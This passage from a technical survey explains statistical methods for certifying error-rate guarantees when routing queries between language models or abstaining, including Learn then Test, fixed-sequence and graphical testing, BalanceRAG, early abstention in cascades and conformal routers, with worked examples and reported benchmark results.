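SC-D's error rates are far below the 20% allowed, so it turns away many queries it could have answered. Stricter targets make this worse. At 5%, SC-D answered between 0% and 40.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, depending on the model, while LEC answered between 44.0% and 65.8%. On TriviaQA at 5%, SC-D answered no questions with any of the four models. SC-LEC also needs more labels than LEC (6,572 versus 2,738 on CommonsenseQA).

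Much of the lost coverage comes from the choice of anchor. The candidate with the largest margin leaves the most room to search, but it is often a fairly strict threshold. Wang and colleagues also tried using the loosest candidate that passed as the anchor. With Qwen2.5-32B, this raised SC-D's coverage from 77.5% to almost 100% on CommonsenseQA, with 16.0% wrong, and from 39.0% to 53.2% on TriviaQA. An operator who wants coverage should probably choose the anchor this way, provided they decide this before seeing the results.

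Coverage was low on TriviaQA because Qwen2.5-32B had fewer answers with a low chance of error. It was right on only 61% of the questions there, compared with 84% on CommonsenseQA, although it ranked its answers about equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.846. Since the margin η equals coverage times the gap between the target and the anchor's error rate, an accurate anchor that answers few queries has little margin. The typical margin was 0.016 on TriviaQA and 0.082 on CommonsenseQA, which allowed searches of 45 and 279 scores, respectively.

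Learn then Test, a competing method with a high-probability guarantee, answered more queries than SC-D in 51 of the 60 combinations of questions, model and target. The tests therefore give little practical reason to prefer SC-LEC, though SC-LEC shows what a valid version of LEC's guarantee requires.

### The part of a cascade that SC-LEC covers

Wang and colleagues also tried SC-LEC in cascades of two Qwen models, where the larger model answers the questions that the smaller one doesn't. The certificate applies only to the smaller model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, with a target error rate of 20%, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 67.2% of the questions and got 8.0% of those wrong. The whole cascade's error rate was 16.1%, which is below the target, but SC-LEC did not guarantee this. These figures imply that the 32-billion-parameter model was wrong on about 33% of the questions it received,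 roughly twice its error rate on all questions.

Extending the certificate to joint thresholds is harder than adding a second anchor. With one model, loosening the threshold by h scores affects only the h queries just beyond it. With two thresholds, a small change in the calibration data can switch the best solution from B alone to both models, which changes the answers to hundreds of queries. Wang and colleagues show that their basic comparison of reserve and instability holds for any routing rule, but each rule needs its own limit on the instability. They do not derive one for joint thresholds. The fixed grid doesn't need such a limit because its bound depends only on the number of combinations and labelled queries.

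## Certifying threshold combinations by statistical tests

A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets doesn't ensure that a particular operator's thresholds are safe. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by treating the choice of thresholds as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator tests a list of threshold combinations on labelled queries and uses only combinations that pass. The method works for any number of thresholds and doesn't assume that error falls when a threshold tightens, so it can handle selective error.

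### One hypothesis per combination

For each threshold combination on the list, the null hypothesis is that its true selective error exceeds α. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the combination. The operator must fix the list before looking at the queries used in the tests.

Suppose a combination gives M answers on the calibration set and K of them are wrong. If the calibration queries are independent draws from the same source as the live ones, K follows a binomial distribution with M trials. The p-value is the chance of K errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly α:

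p = Pr(Bin(M, α) ≤ K)

A low p-value means that an unsafe combination, one with a selective error above α, would rarely make so few errors. For example, an unsafe combination has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

The thousand queries in the example serve as calibration data, and the error target is 10%. The operator also accepts a failure probability δ of 10%, the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold combination.

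| Combination | Answers | Wrong | Wrong at a 10% error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on low scores only | 400 | 20 | 40 | 0.0002 |
| B on low scores only | 550 | 40 | 55 | 0.017 |
| Both on low scores | 650 | 54 | 65 | 0.082 |

Six other distinct combinations give answers. Their observed errors are 13.6% or more, and their p-values are above 0.99.

The operator needs to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of certifying at least one unsafe combination. Certifying every combination with a p-value below 0.10 doesn't do this, because each unsafe combination would have up to a 10% chance of passing, and these chances add up. The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing δ by the number of tests. With nine combinations, each p-value must be at most 0.10/9, or about 0.011. All three p-values in the table are below 0.10, but only A on low scores meets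 this stricter limit.

If the family-wise error rate is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified combination is safe. The operator can therefore use the same calibration data to pick the certified combination that answers the most queries.

### Testing in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction tests each of the nine combinations at level δ/9 and doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring combinations, which give mostly the same answers. In fixed-sequence testing, the operator orders the combinations beforehand, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails.

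This is valid because the procedure can certify an unsafe combination only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order. The chance of that is at most δ, however long the list is.

Suppose data from a separate set of queries suggested the order in the table. The p-values 0.0002, 0.017 and 0.082 are all below 0.10, so all three combinations pass. Any combination tested next fails. The operator can deploy both models on low scores and answer 650 queries, compared with 400 under Bonferroni.

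A poor order can remove this advantage. If A on low and middle scores came second, its 13.6% error would end the procedure with only one combination certified. The operator also can't reorder the list after seeing the p-values, because the argument about the first unsafe combination holds only if the order doesn't depend on the test data.

An operator who is unsure of the order can start several sequences and divide δ among them. In the example, the operator could run one sequence for each of A's four settings, loosening B's threshold step by step in each. Each test then has a level of 0.025. A alone and B alone pass, but the pair with both on low scores fails, so the best certified system answers 550 queries.

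*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2025) uses a similar layout for search engines that first retrieve documents and then rank them. It tests each of m retrieval settings at δ/m. For every setting that passes, it then tests the ranking settings in order, also at δ/m. It limits retrieval loss and ranking loss separately, and neither loss can rise as its setting becomes more cautious. Selective error can rise as thresholds become more cautious, so a fixed sequence of tests, though still valid, may stop at a run of poor thresholds before reaching better ones.

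### High-probability and average guarantees

The failure probability δ is taken over random draws of the calibration set. If many operators each drew a calibration set and ran the tests with δ at 10%, at most 10% of them would certify a combination whose true error exceeds the target. LEC aims for an average guarantee, which allows more operators to exceed the target as long as others stay far enough below it.

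A high-probability guarantee does not imply a guarantee on the average error, or the reverse, although *Two-stage Risk Control* describes the high-probability guarantee as stronger. A high-probability guarantee does not limit the error in the cases where the target is missed. If the target error α and the probability δ of missing it are both 10%, the average error could in principle reach 19% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%). The real average should be much lower, because a threshold combination with an error far above the target rarely passes a test.

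Protecting individual operators reduces coverage. In the example, LEC's rule selected B alone at an 8% target, giving 550 answers, but the p-value for B alone at that target is 0.30, too high to certify it. A alone has a p-value of 0.013, so fixed-sequence testing with A first would certify it and give 400 answers. Bonferroni would certify nothing.

### Learning the order from separate data

A good testing order is hard to guess when there are many thresholds. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) splits the labelled data into two parts. It uses the first part to find the Pareto front, compute a p-value for each setting on it, and sort these settings from lowest to highest p-value. It then runs a fixed-sequence test on the second part.

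In the thousand-query example, six of the nine combinations are on the Pareto front for coverage and selective error. If the first part of the data had the same error rates as the table, sorting by p-value would put A alone first, B alone second and the pair on low scores third. This is the order that led to 650 answers, but the procedure needs extra labels to find it.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older and smaller language model, with three ways of saving computation: dropping words from the input, stopping at an early layer and removing parts of the attention mechanism. Each had a threshold, and the grid had 6,480 combinations. They aimed to keep the loss of accuracy below a limit while using the least computation. On five text classification tasks, at every limit tested, Pareto testing found the settings that used the least computation of all the methods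 with a guarantee.

One competing method ordered the whole grid by p-value. It also kept accuracy within the limit, but it chose more expensive settings because a p-value doesn't distinguish between equally accurate settings that differ in cost. Another method passed a testing budget through the three-dimensional grid. It did well at strict limits but often got worse as the limits loosened, possibly because it spread its budget over too many combinations. Choosing the cheapest setting that appeared to meet the limit, without correcting for multiple tests, broke the limit in more than the permitted 10% of runs.

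The first part of the method doesn't require a full grid search. An off-the-shelf optimizer gave reasonable results with 50 evaluations and better results with more.

### Testing one stage at a time

In a cascade, the operator can also certify each model's answers separately. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, ICLR 2025) applies selective answering to language models that act as judges, predicting which of two answers people would prefer. The system starts with a cheap judge and escalates to a stronger one if the cheap judge isn't confident enough. An error here is a verdict that disagrees with the human preference.

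Jung and colleagues tested the system on a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people there. The cascade, which included the much cheaper Mistral-7B, guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs. In routing terms, that is a selective error below 20% at nearly 80% coverage.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the guarantee assumes disagreement becomes less likely as the judge's confidence rises, which may not hold in practice. They train a separate confidence estimator to rank verdicts better. The general theory of fixed-sequence testing doesn't need this assumption. If a system tests thresholds from strict to loose and stops at the first failure, a poor ranking should reduce its coverage but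 not invalidate the guarantee.

Jia and colleagues adapted the stage-by-stage approach to question answering as a baseline for their method, BalanceRAG. Their version gives each stage half of δ. It first finds the loosest threshold for A at which an upper confidence bound on A's error is at most α. It then does the same for B, using only the queries that A rejected. This deals with the selection effect, because B's bound comes from the queries that B would receive. If each model's error on the queries it answers is at most α, the system's error is too.

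This approach is stricter than it needs to be. In the thousand-query example with a 10% target, A passes on low scores, but B can't add any answers because its error rate on the queries it receives is 13.6%. A joint test counts both models' errors together. A makes 20 fewer errors than the target allows and B makes 9 more, so the pair passes.

### How BalanceRAG passes its testing budget

BalanceRAG searches threshold pairs jointly. Its two branches are the same language model without and with retrieved documents, so its results don't directly show how well the method would route between different models. The statistical procedure would be the same for two models. It works as follows:

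1. Divide the range of each uncertainty score into steps, so that the threshold pairs form a two-dimensional grid.
2. Set aside 40% of the calibration data. Among the pairs with a p-value of at most δ on these data, choose the one with the most answers as the starting pair. If there is none, start with the pair that has the lowest p-value.
3. Compute the binomial p-value of every pair on the other 60%. Give the starting pair a testing budget of δ and all other pairs a budget of zero.
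4. Certify any pair whose p-value is at or below its budget. Pass its budget on to its two looser neighbours, one with a looser first threshold and one with a looser second threshold.
5. Repeat step 4 until no further pair passes, then use the certified pair with the most answers.

The method comes from clinical trials, where it is called sequential graphical testing. The total budget never exceeds δ, which keeps the family-wise error rate within δ. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which each combination's whole budget passes to a single successor.

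Jia and colleagues' default rule shares the budget equally among pairs at the same distance from the start. If a pair is i steps looser in the first threshold and j steps looser in the second, the rule transfers the fraction (i + 1)/(i + j + 2) of its budget to the neighbour with a looser first threshold and the rest to the other neighbour. If every pair on the way passes its test, a pair d steps from the start receives δ/(d + 1). With δ at 10%, a pair ten steps away is then tested at level 0.0091. On a grid of 40 by 40 pairs, Bonferroni would test every pair at level 0.00006.

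The result depends on the starting pair. Suppose the thousand-query example is the test data and the starting pair is chosen using other data. If the procedure starts with A on low scores, that pair passes and each looser neighbour gets a budget of 0.05. One neighbour is the pair with both models on low scores. Its p-value of 0.082 exceeds this budget, so the procedure ends with 400 answers. If the procedure starts with B on low scores, it fails at the same neighbour and ends with 550. It reaches 650 only if it starts at the pair with both models on low scores.

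If the starting pair fails, the procedure certifies nothing, because no other pair has any budget. This is more likely under the paper's printed algorithm than under the rule in its main text. The algorithm accepts any starting pair with an observed error of at most α, and the one with the most answers will often have an error very close to α. The main text requires a p-value of at most δ, which keeps the observed error below α by a margin.

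The budget also moves only towards looser thresholds, so BalanceRAG can't tighten one threshold and loosen the other, although the best pair at a slightly different target may require that. The starting point, chosen using the data set aside in step 2, therefore has to be in the right region.

### BalanceRAG's results

Jia and colleagues tested eight language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. They split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times, with δ at 10%. The score was semantic entropy over 20 sampled answers. The table gives the average number of right answers each system returned on the test half.

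| Questions and model | Error target | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Stage by stage | BalanceRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 11% | 988 | 1,390 | 1,028 | 1,643 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 15% | 1,371 | 1,876 | 1,917 | 2,073 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | 11% | 1,780 | 2,036 | 1,849 | 2,288 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B | 12% | 1,836 | 2,706 | 2,310 | 2,629 |
| SQuAD, Llama 8B | 14% | 194 | 1,853 | 1,835 | 1,842 |
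| Natural Questions, Llama 8B | 15% | 158 | 734 | 698 | 709 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3B | 15% | none | 489 | none | 447 |

BalanceRAG returned more correct answers than stage-by-stage calibration in every row. The difference was large on TriviaQA at strict targets and small on SQuAD, where the first branch could answer very few questions and nearly all answers came from retrieval.

The "none" entries for the stage-by-stage method probably make it look worse than it is. They occur where the first stage has no acceptable threshold. In the algorithm as printed, that stage would accept nothing and pass every query to the second, which could then meet the target alone. For Llama 3B on Natural Questions, always retrieving gave 489 right answers at the same target, so a stage-by-stage system should have been able to come close to that number.

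On SQuAD, a system that always retrieves documents returned more right answers than BalanceRAG in all 72 combinations of model and target. Part of the reason is that BalanceRAG chooses the pair of thresholds that gives the most answers, not the most right answers. With Llama 8B at an 18% target, both systems answered nearly every question, but BalanceRAG answered 8.4% of them without retrieval and lost ten right answers out of 1,853. The always-retrieve system could also use the whole calibration half for its tests. BalanceRAG's advantage on these questions is that it retrieves documents less often.

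The comparison with Bonferroni used Llama 8B and 500 random splits. The last column gives the share of splits in which the error on the test half was within the target.

| Error target | Method | Coverage | Selective error | Within target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Bonferroni | 51.9% | 7.8% | 100% |
| 10% | BalanceRAG | 71.8% | 8.9% | 94.2% |
| 10% | No statistical test | 81.2% | 10.2% | 40.2% |
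| 12% | Bonferroni | 72.0% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 12% | BalanceRAG | 86.0% | 10.9% | 95.6% |
| 12% | No statistical test | 93.5% | 12.3% | 34.8% |

The method without a test chose the threshold pair that answered the most queries among those whose error on the calibration data was below the target. It missed the target in about 60% of splits or more, which shows how often such a search picks a pair that met the target on the calibration data only by chance. Bonferroni never missed the target, though misses were allowed in up to 10% of splits. Because it was so conservative, its coverage was 14 to 20 percentage points lower than BalanceRAG's.

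These results also depend on the rule for matching answers to references. Under the default rule, sentence similarity, Llama 8B got 20.2% of TriviaQA questions wrong without retrieval and 14.8% with it. When a language model judged the answers instead, the error rates were 12.8% without retrieval and 26.9% with it. Changing the rule therefore reverses which branch is better, and an operator who does so has to recalibrate BalanceRAG.

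### Adding a limit on retrieval

An operator may also want to limit how often the system uses the second branch. *Learn then Test* handles several limits at once by computing a p-value for each limit and using the highest one to test the combination. A combination is then certified only if it passes the test for every limit, and the family-wise error rate stays within δ.

Jia and colleagues used this to limit retrieval at an error target of 15%. With Llama 3B on TriviaQA and no limit, the system answered 41.6% of questions without retrieval and 35.4% with it, and gave 2,073 correct answers. With a limit of 20%, it answered 53.2% without retrieval and 12.8% with it, and correct answers fell to 1,781. The drop was much smaller with the stronger Qwen2.5 7B, from 2,738 correct answers to 2,692.

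The limit appears to apply only to answers that the system accepted from the second branch. In the run with Llama 3B, the first branch answered 53.2% of questions, so the system must have retrieved documents for the other 46.8%, more than twice the limit. It then rejected most of the answers from the second branch. The paper's formula counts every query sent to the second branch, which is the right quantity for an operator who needs to limit retrieval, but the published figures don't match that formula. An operator should check that the count includes queries whose answers the system later rejects.

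### Certifying coverage as well as error

A system can meet a strict error target by answering almost no queries. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore jointly certify an upper bound α on selective error, a minimum coverage π, and a lower bound on the system's net value. Net value is the total benefit of the answers minus a penalty for each abstention.

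For each of m threshold pairs, the procedure takes the average of Z − αS over the n calibration queries and adds a margin for chance:

√(2v · log(64m/δ) / n) + 7 · log(64m/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here v is the observed variance of Z − αS. A pair qualifies if the total is zero or less and an exact lower confidence bound on its coverage is at least π. The procedure chooses the qualifying pair with the highest lower bound on net value. If none qualifies, it reports that the problem is infeasible.

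The guarantee also requires a minimum number of calibration queries:

n ≥ 32 · log(32m/δ) / π

With nine pairs, δ at 10% and a coverage floor of 50%, this is 510. With 35 pairs, δ at 5% and a floor of 1%, it is about 32,000. The thresholds and the scores must come from other data, so the operator needs separate sets for training, choosing the candidate pairs and issuing the certificate.

Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee certification. In the thousand-query example at a 10% target, A on low scores has an average of −0.020 and a margin of 0.039, so it fails, and so do all the other pairs. With the same error rates, A alone would need about 2,500 queries to pass the error test, and the pair with both models on low scores would need about 10,500. The exact binomial test with a Bonferroni correction would certify that pair with about 2,600 queries.

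The binomial test does better here because each answer is either right or wrong. Yu and Liu's margin also covers losses with values in between, such as the share of pixels a model mislabels. For routing, an operator can certify error and coverage jointly by combining two binomial p-values as in *Learn then Test*. With a coverage floor of 60%, the pair on low scores has a p-value of 0.082 for error and less than 0.001 for coverage. It passes at a δ of 10% if the operator tests it first.

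Yu and Liu tested their certificate only on images and simulated data. On one image segmentation task, it certified 22 percentage points more coverage than a standard bound that ignores the variance. On another, where the loss was binary and varied more, the standard bound certified 4.3 points more. In 480 simulated runs, the procedure found 330 infeasible, and none of the other 150 broke its limits.

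### Labels, strict targets and more thresholds

Even a combination that makes no errors must give a minimum number of answers to be certified, because its p-value after M answers is (1 − α)^M. The table gives this minimum for δ = 10%. The last two columns use a Bonferroni correction for grids with 40 settings per threshold.

| Error target | One combination | Two thresholds (1,600 combinations) | Three thresholds (64,000 combinations) |
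|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 92 | 127 |
| 5% | 45 | 189 | 261 |
| 1% | 230 | 964 | 1,331 |

These are numbers of answers, so the number of queries needed is larger. At a 1% target and 10% coverage, certifying two thresholds requires at least 9,640 labelled queries, each with answers from both models. Even more are needed if a few of the answers are wrong.

A fixed sequence that starts from the strictest threshold may end at its first test, because coverage there is so low that the test has only a handful of accepted answers to use. In an image-classification test with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images.

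With a Bonferroni correction, the required number of answers grows with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so adding a third threshold increases it less than the size of the grid suggests. At a 5% error target, the minimum rises from 189 to 261 answers. The correction has a larger effect on a combination whose error is close to the target, which can pass a single test at the 10% level but needs far more data to pass at a thousandth of that level.

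Passing a budget through the grid becomes less effective with more thresholds, because each combination's budget is split among more neighbours. If combinations at the same distance from the start receive equal shares, one ten steps away gets δ/11 with two thresholds, δ/66 with three and δ/286 with four. This fits the experiments with BERT, where graphical testing in three dimensions often performed worse. Jia and colleagues expect that larger systems will need more scalable search and calibration.

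Pareto testing seems the better choice for three or more models. It tests every combination at the full δ however many thresholds there are, and an operator can use any search method on the first part of the data. It still needs enough labels to find a good order, because one unsafe combination near the front of the sequence ends the test.

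## Reducing cost: early abstention and routing before a model answers

A system that meets its error target can still be expensive to run, and much of the expense can come from queries it never answers. An operator can reduce this expense by letting a cheap model abstain on behalf of the whole system, or by choosing a model for each query before the expensive one runs.

### The expected cost of a cascade

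Let dₘ be the average cost of running model m on the queries that reach it, including any extra samples for its uncertainty score. The expected cost per query adds up these costs, each multiplied by the chance that a query gets that far:

E[cost] = d₁ + d₂ · Pr(u₁ > λ₁) + d₃ · Pr(u₁ > λ₁ and u₂ > λ₂) + …

Models tend to be uncertain about the same queries, so the chance of reaching model 3 is not the product of the first two models' separate rejection rates. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* gives an equivalent formula that groups queries by the model where they stop. A query that stops at model m costs d₁ + … + dₘ.

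Suppose that in the thousand-query example A costs 1 unit per query and B costs 10, and that each model accepts only low scores:

| System | Answers | Selective error | Total cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 400 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| B alone | 550 | 7.3% | 10,000 | 18.2 |
| A, then B | 650 | 8.3% | 7,000 | 10.8 |
| B, then A | 650 | 7.4% | 10,450 | 16.1 |

When A runs first, each of its 400 answers costs 1 unit. B's 250 answers cost 11 units each, since A has already run on those queries. The 350 abstentions also cost 11 units each, because the system abstains only after both models have run. Abstentions make up 55% of the total cost. In a longer cascade, an abstention has the highest cost of any query, the same as an answer from the last model. A spending limit therefore has to count queries whose answers the system later rejects, as BalanceRAG's limit on retrieval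 does.

### Early abstention

Zellinger and colleagues reduce this cost by letting every model abstain for the whole system. Each model except the last has two thresholds, λₘ for answering and a looser one, ξₘ, for abstaining:

- If uₘ ≤ λₘ, the system returns model m's answer.
- If λₘ < uₘ ≤ ξₘ, it passes the query to the next model.
- If uₘ > ξₘ, it abstains without running any further models.

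The last model can't pass a query on, so it has a single threshold above which it abstains. A cascade of k models therefore has 2k − 1 thresholds.

*Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* introduced this design in 2024 as "hierarchical chains with multi-level abstention". On MMLU, such a chain cut the error rate of Llama 3 405B by 30% when it could abstain on 20% of queries. This result doesn't show how much of the gain came from abstaining early, a question Zellinger and colleagues took up a year later. The answer affects how operators build cascades, because they can add abstention at the last model to any finished cascade, but early abstention requires access to the scores inside it.

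In the thousand-query example, suppose A abstains when its score is high. B then runs on 300 queries instead of 600, and the total cost falls from 7,000 units to 4,000. The system gives 550 answers with 29 wrong (5.3%), compared with 650 answers and 54 wrong without early abstention. The earlier rule that accepts B's low scores only after a middle score from A gives the same counts.

The lower error also makes the system easier to certify. Its binomial p-value at the 8% target is about 0.01, compared with 0.30 for B alone, which answers as many queries at two and a half times the cost. However, the extra threshold adds more combinations to search and test.

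### Weighing errors, cost and abstentions

To choose among such systems, Zellinger and colleagues add a cost term to the total penalty from the earlier sections:

L = E[Z] + c · (1 − E[S]) + μ · E[cost]

Here c is again the penalty for an abstention, and μ is the penalty for each unit of cost. In the example, early abstention removes 25 errors, adds 100 abstentions and saves 3,000 units. It lowers L if 100c < 25 + 3,000μ, which means c < 0.25 + 30μ. The limit on c is 0.25 if cost doesn't matter (μ = 0) and 0.40 if μ = 0.005.

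An operator who doesn't know c and μ can look at the whole trade-off. Each set of thresholds gives an error rate, a cost and an abstention rate, which together define a point in three dimensions. The Pareto front of these points is a two-dimensional surface. A stricter answering threshold usually reduces errors and raises cost. A stricter abstention threshold reduces errors but increases abstentions, and at an early model it also saves money.

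Because the surfaces for two cascades are hard to compare by eye, Zellinger and colleagues choose the best thresholds for each pair of penalties on a grid and average the resulting values of L.

### Tests of early abstention

Early abstention depends on whether small models can predict when a large one will abstain. To test this, Zellinger and colleagues set the last model's threshold so that it abstained on 20% or 30% of queries, then predicted those abstentions from the earlier models' scores. The predictions were often right when they covered only a small share of the abstentions.

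Suppose the last model abstains on 30% of queries, the small models predict a fifth of those abstentions, and 80% of their predictions are correct. The system then abstains early on 7.5% of all queries, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%. If an early abstention costs a tenth as much as a normal query, total cost falls by 6.75%.

The main experiment covered 16 two-model cascades of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models on six benchmarks. The researchers used the copula-based method to fit the thresholds on about 300 examples per benchmark and tested them on about 1,000. The table compares early abstention with abstention at the last model only. Loss, error and cost are relative changes, and abstention is in percentage points.

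| Benchmark | Loss | Error | Cost | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.2% | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | −1.9% | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −3.2% | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +2.0% | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.7% | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 |
| XSum (summaries) | −7.3% | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 |
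| Average | −2.2% | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 |

Much of the average improvement in loss comes from XSum, and the average over the other five benchmarks is 1.2%. Improvements were largest when the penalty for cost was moderate or high and the penalty for abstention was low or moderate. In the three cascades that went from a Llama model with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters to the one with 405 billion, cost fell by 18% to 22% and the abstention rate rose by 8 to 11 percentage points.

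Some pairs did much worse with early abstention. On TriviaQA, the loss rose by 16.9% for GPT-4o mini followed by GPT-4o, and by 10.0% for GPT-4o mini followed by Qwen 72B. On GSM8K, it rose by 11.8% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model followed by Qwen 72B, and that cascade's cost rose by 18.3%. With ideal thresholds, the loss couldn't rise, because the system could set ξ₁ so loose that the first model never abstained. The likely causes are the small training sets, the approximate statistical model and the optimiser.

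The 5.0% drop in errors also doesn't mean that the answers became more reliable, because the loss counts errors as a share of all queries and abstaining more lowers that share. If the reported error rates use the same definition, the average fell from 13.7% to 13.0% of queries while coverage fell by 4.1 points. For a cascade that answered 80% of queries before the change, selective error (the error rate among answered queries) would stay at about 17%. The cost saving is the clearer benefit, and an operator with an error target should measure selective error separately.

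### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

A high uncertainty score from a cheap model can mean that the query needs a better model, or that no model will answer it well. Early abstention treats both cases alike. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, ICML 2026) tries to separate them for classification tasks, where the answer is one of a fixed set of labels. The cheap model's loss consists of irreducible loss, which even the stronger model would incur, for instance because the query is ambiguous, and reducible loss, which the stronger model would avoid.

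If the cheap model answers, the expected penalty is the sum of the two losses. Passing the query on leaves the irreducible loss and adds a fixed routing penalty, while abstaining has its own fixed penalty. The router picks the lowest of the three. With illustrative penalties of 0.05 for routing and 0.30 for abstaining:

| Query | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss | Cheap model answers | Pass on | Abstain |
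|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.04** | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Hard for the cheap model | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 | **0.07** | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 | **0.30** |

The last two queries have the same total loss, so a threshold on total uncertainty would treat them the same way.

The thousand-query example shows a similar pattern if B answers every query it receives. When A's score is in the middle range, A gets 25% of queries wrong and B gets 23% wrong, so passing a query to B lowers the error rate by only 2 percentage points. When A's score is high, A gets 67% wrong and B gets 45% wrong, so passing a query to B lowers the error rate by 22 points.

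The router uses the cheap model's prediction, so it has to run that model first. It groups queries by predicted label and confidence, then estimates the two losses for each group from calibration data with several independent labels per query. Suppose the cheap model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for a whole group. People might be evenly split on every query, or half the queries might be clearly "yes" and the rest clearly "no". One label per query can't distinguish these cases, but with two, the annotators disagree about half the time in the first case and never in the second.

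Peale and colleagues prove that the router's expected penalty exceeds that of the best router using only the cheaper model's predictions by at most Bε, where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the estimated mix of label probabilities in each group is from the true mix. This bound holds for any combination of penalties without retraining, but it doesn't limit selective error. The main result assumes that the stronger model has access to the true label probabilities, so it doesn't cover two language models that each have information the other lacks.

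In experiments, separating the losses clearly helped on synthetic data but made little difference on three real datasets of images and sentence pairs with many human labels. In those datasets, the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell together, and total uncertainty worked about as well once the researchers had calibrated the cheap model. A regression trained to predict the reducible loss did better on some datasets when the loss function stayed fixed. The option to abstain was more useful. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the three-way choice had a lower total penalty than either two-way choice.

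### Choosing between a standard and a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which makes them expensive even on simple questions. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model's probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question to choose between that model and a reasoning model. The standard model doesn't need to write out an answer first.

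The method uses conformal prediction to turn the probabilities into a set of plausible options. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff, which is determined from calibration data. If exactly one option remains, the standard model answers. Otherwise the reasoning model does. For the question about metals, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, a cutoff of 0.20 leaves only mercury, so the standard model answers. A cutoff of 0.12 also keeps gallium, so the question goes to the reasoning model.

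Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α over all questions, but it does not guarantee the accuracy of the answers that CP-Router returns. If 5% of sets miss the right option and half of all sets have one option, up to 10% of the standard model's answers could be wrong. Even the guarantee on sets assumes that α is fixed in advance, but Su and colleagues use the test questions themselves to choose the α that gives the most varied and balanced set sizes.

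CP-Router was tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks with two pairs of models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with always using the reasoning model, it saved 5.7% to 22.8% of output tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 1.9 percentage points lower to 1.8 points higher. A plain threshold on the highest option probability sometimes came close. On elementary mathematics with the larger pair, a threshold of 0.7 saved 20.8% of tokens at 92.1% accuracy, while CP-Router saved 22.8% at 92.4%. The same threshold saved almost nothing on some other benchmarks, so CP-Router's main benefit seems to be that it adjusts its cutoff to each benchmark.

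### A gate that sees only the prompt

A prompt-only router avoids running the cheap model on queries that go to the expensive one. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, built one with a limit on failures. A logistic regression on the query's embedding estimates the chance that the cheap model is a safe choice. If the estimate is above a threshold, the query goes to the cheap model. Otherwise it goes to the expensive one, so the system never abstains.

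A violation occurs when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive model would have been right. If both would be wrong, the query counts as safe. The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the violation rate among queries sent to the cheap model is at most α. This limits only the errors caused by routing, so selective error, the cheap model's total error rate on those queries, could be much higher.

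Uddin and Bauer's procedure doesn't fully establish this guarantee. It computes an exact upper confidence bound at each threshold and takes the loosest threshold that passes, which gives many unsafe thresholds a chance to pass by luck. A fixed-sequence test would avoid this problem. Uddin and Bauer mention it but didn't use it in their experiments.

They routed between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per query, with δ at 10%:

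| Questions | Violation limit | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate | Rate if all go to Mixtral | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35.4% | 35% |
| MMLU | 20% | 90.3% | 19.1% | about 22% | 87% |

Tuning the threshold on validation data without a margin for chance gave a violation rate of 31.7% on GSM8K, above the limit. All these figures come from a single data split.

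The limits are loose. On MMLU, sending every question to Mixtral would have exceeded the limit by less than 2 points, so a small improvement from the gate was enough to meet it. On about 17% of all MMLU questions, the system returned a wrong answer from Mixtral when GPT-4 would have been right.

Uddin and Bauer also give a way to check whether a limit is achievable. If a share π of queries is safe for the cheap model, the gate must accept safe queries at least C times as often as unsafe ones, where

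C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

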